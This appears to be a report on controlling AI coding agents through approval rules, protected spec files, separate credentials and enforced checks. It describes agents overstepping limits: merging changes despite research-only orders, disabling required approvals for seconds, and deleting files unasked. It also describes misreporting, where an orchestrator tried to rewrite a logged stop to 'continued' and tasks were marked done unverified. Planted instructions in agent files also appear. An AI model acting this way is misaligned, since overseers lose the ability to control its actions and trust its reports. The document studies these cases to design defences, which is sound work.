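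A reasonable compromise is to consult most people and give a few a veto. The volunteers who run Toolshed should decide its purpose and ordinary behaviour after consulting members and developers. If a line protects a particular person, weakening it should require the agreement of that person or their representative. For the shared computer, that means the library's staff. Because this lets outsiders hold up a change that doesn't harm them, the veto should cover only changes that weaken the line protecting them. The team has no right to remove some limits, such as those that privacy law imposes.

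Under that rule, the volunteers and the staff have to find a version both can accept. They settle on a limit of 60 idle minutes on members' own devices and 30 on the counter computer. The developer then has to maintain two limits instead of one, but that is a smaller problem than a stranger reading a neighbour's account.

### One change request, line by line

The table below applies this to Toolshed's document. It combines the arrangements described above, in which people decide about rules, agents write drafts, and agents maintain the descriptions on their own. No experiment supports this combination. Anyone, including an agent, can propose a change to any row.

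| Part of the document | Who may edit the text | Who approves | What happens to the request for 60 minutes |
| :---- | :---- | :---- | :---- |
| Goals | The volunteers | The volunteers, at a meeting | Line 1 stays the same |
| Required behaviour | An agent may draft | The volunteers, and the library's staff if the change weakens protection at the counter | Line 2 becomes 60 idle minutes on members' own devices and 30 on the counter computer |
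| Limits on agents | The volunteers | The volunteers, never during the task that the limit would affect | The agent asks to extend sessions that are already open, which needs a command on the live database. The volunteers refuse, and line 6 stays the same |
| Acceptance criteria | An agent may draft, but not change them once building starts | A volunteer, before building starts | After 45 idle minutes, a member at home is still signed in and a member at the counter is not |
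| Descriptions | Agents | Nobody in advance; a script checks paths and names | The agent moves both limits into a settings file and corrects the link from line 2 |

The row for acceptance criteria needs as much protection as the rule. If the agent could replace 45 minutes with 20, a site with a single 30-minute limit would pass the check at home. A site with a single 60-minute limit would fail only a check that the agent could then delete. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show every revision of an acceptance criterion as a before-and-after comparison, which would make such an edit easy to spot.

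Suppose the agent finds no reliable way to recognise the counter computer. It could shorten line 2 to "60 idle minutes" and drop the criterion about the counter, and the remaining text would match the code. Under the rules in the table, it must stop and report the problem instead, because the volunteers decide on both edits and the first also needs the staff's agreement. It can draft options for them: a setting that a librarian switches on once in that computer's browser, a box for members to tick when they sign in, or 30 minutes for everyone.

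Urgent fixes need an exception, but only for the code. If members are losing reservations on a Saturday morning, the developer can raise the limit at once and file the request on Monday. Line 2 and its test stay as they are until the volunteers decide. The test will fail all weekend, which is a nuisance but keeps anyone from forgetting that the decision is still pending.

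## Enforcing approval rules

Toolshed's volunteers have agreed that nobody changes line 2 without their approval. If the rule is only written in AGENTS.md, an agent can still edit the line, and the edit stands unless somebody notices it. Having the repository block the edit until a volunteer approves it enforces the rule regardless of how the agent interprets it.

### Three grades of enforcement

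Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, sorts frameworks for spec-driven development by what the agent is able to ignore:

- *Persuasion*: the rules are instructions to the model, which may ignore them.
- *Front-loaded structure*: people put their effort into a strong spec and plan, then trust the agent to build what these describe. Hartman's example is Spec Kit.
- *Controls the agent cannot edit*: programs and settings outside the agent's reach decide whether the work goes ahead.

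Consort, Hartman's own framework, relies on the last of these. An ordinary program, not a model, decides which step comes next and waits at each gate until a person approves. Once somebody has approved the spec and the list of tests, Consort records their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and checks for changes during the build. The agent can write any code, but it can't delete the tests used to check that code. A test counts as passed only if it has run successfully against a temporary copy of a real database.

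Hartman hasn't shown that this leads to better software. The paper compares the designs of five frameworks, including Hartman's own, and leaves the experiment on results for later. The three grades are still useful because they show how much common measures depend on the agent's cooperation.

| Measure | Grade | What defeats it |
| :---- | :---- | :---- |
| A line in AGENTS.md | Persuasion | The agent overlooks the line or gives something else priority |
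| A detailed plan that a person approves before the build | Front-loaded structure | The agent departs from the plan while building |
| A read-only file | A control the agent cannot edit, if the agent has its own login | An agent with the developer's login makes the file writable again |
| Required review by a named owner | A control the agent cannot edit, if the agent can't act as the owner | The agent approves through the owner's account or switches the requirement off |
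| Separate credentials for the agent | A control the agent cannot edit | Somebody leaves a more powerful password where the agent can read it |

Read-only files and required reviews both depend on the agent having separate credentials from the developer. An agent with the developer's login can usually undo any restriction the developer can.

Many written rules have no ready-made control that can enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compares the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16 percent of the rules had a matching control that a developer could use without writing code, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking the command before it runs, but it has no such control for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because enforcing that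 rule requires judging what counts as a secret. Nothing in the file shows the developer that only the first rule can be enforced this way. Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules, so the percentages apply only to the ones it found. They also exclude controls outside Claude Code, such as those on the platform that stores the code, which is often the better place to enforce a rule about approval.

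### An agent that ran its own checks

The workflow that Abdo and Brom studied relies almost entirely on persuading agents to follow its rules. They used it for nine features in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, several Python programs, technical books and the paper about the workflow itself. It has six stages, and the user has to approve each document before the next stage starts. During the build, a main agent called the orchestrator hands each task to a new agent, the executor, with a list of the files it may change.

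After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. If a file that no task declared has changed, the orchestrator should stop. But the orchestrator itself runs the check, records the result and decides whether to stop.

It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The executor caused only one, by running an unrequested syntax check that left temporary files behind. Cloud-synchronisation software caused six, and a test command that rebuilt some files caused one. In the other three, the orchestrator had changed files outside any task because the authors had requested or authorised it.

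| What the orchestrator did after recording an undeclared change | Cases |
| :---- | ----: |
| Stopped because of the check | 4 |
| Recorded a reason and continued | 3 |
| Put the change down to outside software; a failed task stopped the round anyway | 2 |
| Deleted the files without asking, then paused | 1 |
| Logged a stop, then tried to turn it into a pass | 1 |

In the last case, the orchestrator logged the stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to "yes, continued". The script edited the wrong row, so the stop is still in the log. The work continued, and the orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later without having heard from the authors.

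The trouble there had started when the orchestrator asked the authors whether to replace the figures in a book chapter and took an unclear reply as consent. It then added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them out within two minutes. Once the figures had changed, the authors objected and ordered a reversal, which the check flagged.

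People also loosened the controls. After two of the four stops, work resumed under the authors' order to carry on without asking at each step.

The true number of undeclared changes is higher than 11. Abdo and Brom found others in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. At least three times, the orchestrator also took a new inventory that absorbed changes made outside the tasks. Abdo and Brom give no total because deciding whether a change they had authorised counts as undeclared often takes judgement.

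The executor left only one undeclared change in the folder, but this doesn't show that the file lists worked. Every run had such a list, so the executor might have behaved just as well without one. Qu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without a written scope, so they could attribute a difference to it. A study without a comparison group can show that a failure happens and how it unfolds, but not what the controls prevented. For example, one attempt to rewrite a stop is enough to establish that an agent may do this. The figure of 11 in 247 is also not a good forecast for other teams, because Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, ran every project themselves and had Claude Code analyse the logs.

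In a comparison from scientific software by Dhruv and colleagues, loops of agents stayed within their limits when a program enforced them. When the limits were only in the prompt, the loops exceeded them, and one ran for 67 rounds against a limit of 30.

An agent's claim that a task is finished is also weak evidence. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real working sessions in which agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files. For 186 of those items (57.8 percent), it found no verification between the edit and the completion mark. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the check into software that can impose a stop the model can't rewrite, though they haven't tested this.

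In their workflow, each document has a status field that the agent updates after the user approves in words, so an agent could mark a document as approved without asking anyone. *BTAE* (2026) describes a system that keeps approvals outside the document, so an agent can't approve a change by typing "approved" into the text. For high-risk changes, the system accepts only a person's approval.

### Whose act an approval records

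An approval stored outside the document can still come from an agent. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a three-engineer London start-up that builds credit analysis software. Manji, the start-up's technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through one personal GitHub account.

From October 3, 2026, a change could be merged into the main version of the code only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test had passed. All 263 merges up to October 16, excluding those by an automatic update bot, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27 percent), an agent using Manji's account had submitted the only valid approval. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs of being an agent's work, but GitHub recorded it as written by one person and approved by another.

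For some of those 71 changes, Manji had made the decision and an agent passed it on, while for others Manji left the decision to the agent. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which, and nobody can reconstruct it now. An approval records the act of an account, so it is evidence of a person's decision only if no other person or software can use that account.

Even a person's own approval may mean less than it seems to. One of the two other engineers lets agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checks their findings and decides. This is reasonable, but the approval then means that the engineer checked the agents' findings, not that they read the change. The same engineer once approved two changes on one condition. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the condition being met. The same thing could happen if a Toolshed volunteer approves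 60 minutes "as long as the counter stays at 30", so it is safer to refuse the change until it includes the counter's limit.

The shared account also let agents change the controls. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Starting the next day, during a recorded emergency, agents turned off enforcement while they made individual merges. Written instructions did little to stop agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for agents to read, but a technical mechanism fully backed only three of them.

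Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, but the rule that counts approvals also has to exclude those accounts, because on GitHub an account that can open a pull request can also submit a review. A team could require approval from a list of owners that contains only people, and let only people change the protection settings. Bashi AI hadn't tried this when the paper appeared, and its agents were still using the lead's account. The 27 percent figure comes from two weeks at one small company and may be unusual, but any team whose agents share a person's login has the same gap in its records.

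### Apache's draft rules for publishing

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, is preparing guidance on what those projects should write in AGENTS.md. *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* was still under review in September 2026. Its main purpose is to keep agents from publishing. An agent may write to a branch (a separate line of work) or a folder of drafts, but it must not post, merge or release anything. It must not approve its own work even if it has permission to, and a named person has to do the merging or posting. An agent that can't follow a rule should stop and name the rule.

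Apache wants the agent's instructions to match the project's practice, partly for legal reasons. According to the draft, since August 2, 2026 the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public, unless a person has reviewed it and a named person holds editorial responsibility. Apache warns that a project which merges agents' work unread "has the wording but not the substance", and tells projects to delete any rule they won't enforce.

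The draft is too optimistic about what the wording can do. It argues that telling an agent not to post stops it from posting, whereas telling a human to review doesn't. On Hartman's scale, both instructions are persuasion. The merging agent at Bashi AI had also been told not to act. A project that is serious about the rule should keep the password for its release channel away from the agent. The sentence in AGENTS.md then mainly explains to the agent why its attempt failed. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0004* (2026), a set of principles from one of the foundation's own projects, calls for both a human in the loop whenever an agent changes the state of a project and a secure, closed-off environment for agents by default.

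### Protecting the file itself

Outsiders can plant text in an instruction file, for example through a contribution that nobody reads closely. Agents may then follow that text as if the team had written it. Three measures limit this risk and also protect the file from the team's own agents.

GitHub advises companies to require a person to review changes to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and similar files before they take effect. A file called CODEOWNERS lists who owns which files. GitHub's *About code owners* says this file must be on the branch the change will be merged into. An agent that adds itself to the list in its own branch therefore doesn't become an owner for that change. The list should also assign owners to the CODEOWNERS file itself, or the agent could get its edit to that file merged separately.

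Another safeguard is a version history that the agent can't rewrite, which lets the team undo a bad edit. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system that seals its record of installed instruction files with a secret key. By default, the seal reveals accidental damage but not deliberate forgery by a program running under the same login, because that program can read the key. A history on a server where the agent's account can add entries but not remove them avoids this weakness.

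Finally, the team can pin each run to an approved version, so that the agent loads the text the owners approved rather than whatever is in its working folder. Otherwise an edit can take effect before anyone has accepted it. GitHub's review agent can use instruction files from a branch that is still under development. This is a convenient way to test new instructions, as GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) points out, but a proposed change might then include the instructions an agent uses to review it.

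A pin should include a hash, not just a version name, because people can forget to update the name. In the company system that prompted Azarang's research, the release name was wrong for twelve releases in a row while every hash was correct. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (2026) describes a tool that records the version of each package of agent settings it installs and, where possible, a hash of the content. The tool doesn't cover an AGENTS.md that the team maintains by hand, but a short script can compare that file with the approved copy before each run and block the run if they differ.

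### Approvals given without reading

All these controls ultimately depend on a person paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

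Anthropic was arguing for that automatic check, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. People are probably more careful with their own projects. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency among practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said that they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent that they approved them by default, and 33.6 percent that they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such answers, so the real figures may be worse.

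The requests are often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything hidden in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products show the raw command, which people without technical training typically can't assess. Toolshed's volunteers would be approving text they don't understand.

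Users can judge a sentence about how long members stay signed in. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. The gap is consistent with people engaging more with a text about what they want, though plans may also deserve rejection more often.

There is good reason for people to review the statement of intent rather than individual commands. Suppose a developer gets 100 approval requests a day and spends ten seconds on each. That takes about 17 minutes a day, and the reviews may still miss most of the dangerous commands. Reviewing two proposed changes to the document a week, at five minutes each, takes ten minutes a week. Automatic checks and limited credentials can handle most commands, but a check for destructive actions can't be used to determine whether the volunteers want 30 minutes or 60.

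### A minimum set-up for a small team

Several of the measures below come from Manji's checklist. Each row includes a sign that the measure has failed, because a control that somebody has switched off or bypassed can otherwise look like one that works.

| Measure | Sign that it has failed |
| :---- | :---- |
| Only people are on the list of owners, and the platform requires an owner's approval for the intent document, AGENTS.md, the acceptance tests and the list itself | One of these files has changed, and no owner approved the final version |
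| The agent has its own account and can't use an owner's | An owner doesn't remember giving an approval |
| Only people can change the protection settings | The log shows that a requirement was off, even for ten seconds |
| The agent has no password for the live database or for publishing | A command reaches the database, or something appears in public and nobody can name the person who released it |
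| The platform runs the tests and checks, not the agent | The record says "passed", but no successful run exists for the version that went in |
| Each run loads the approved document and records its hash | The recorded hash matches no approved version |
| Owners see a short before-and-after comparison | An owner can't explain what a change they approved was for |

The row on tests comes from another incident at Bashi AI. On October 1, a script recorded four changes as passing when three had failed the required test and the fourth had not been tested. The script had read a general status instead of the result of that test, so anyone looking for the sign should open the test run itself.

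Software can detect most of these signs, but not whether the owner has forgotten or never understood an approval. To check for that, somebody can pick three approvals a month and ask the owner what changed and why. Manji similarly suggests occasionally asking reviewers what they read and what they leave to tools. If a Toolshed volunteer can't answer, it may help to send fewer or shorter changes for approval before adding another reviewer, who would face the same workload.

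A developer who works alone can drop the monthly questions but should keep the separate account, which makes the agent the author of its changes and lets the developer approve them as the second party.
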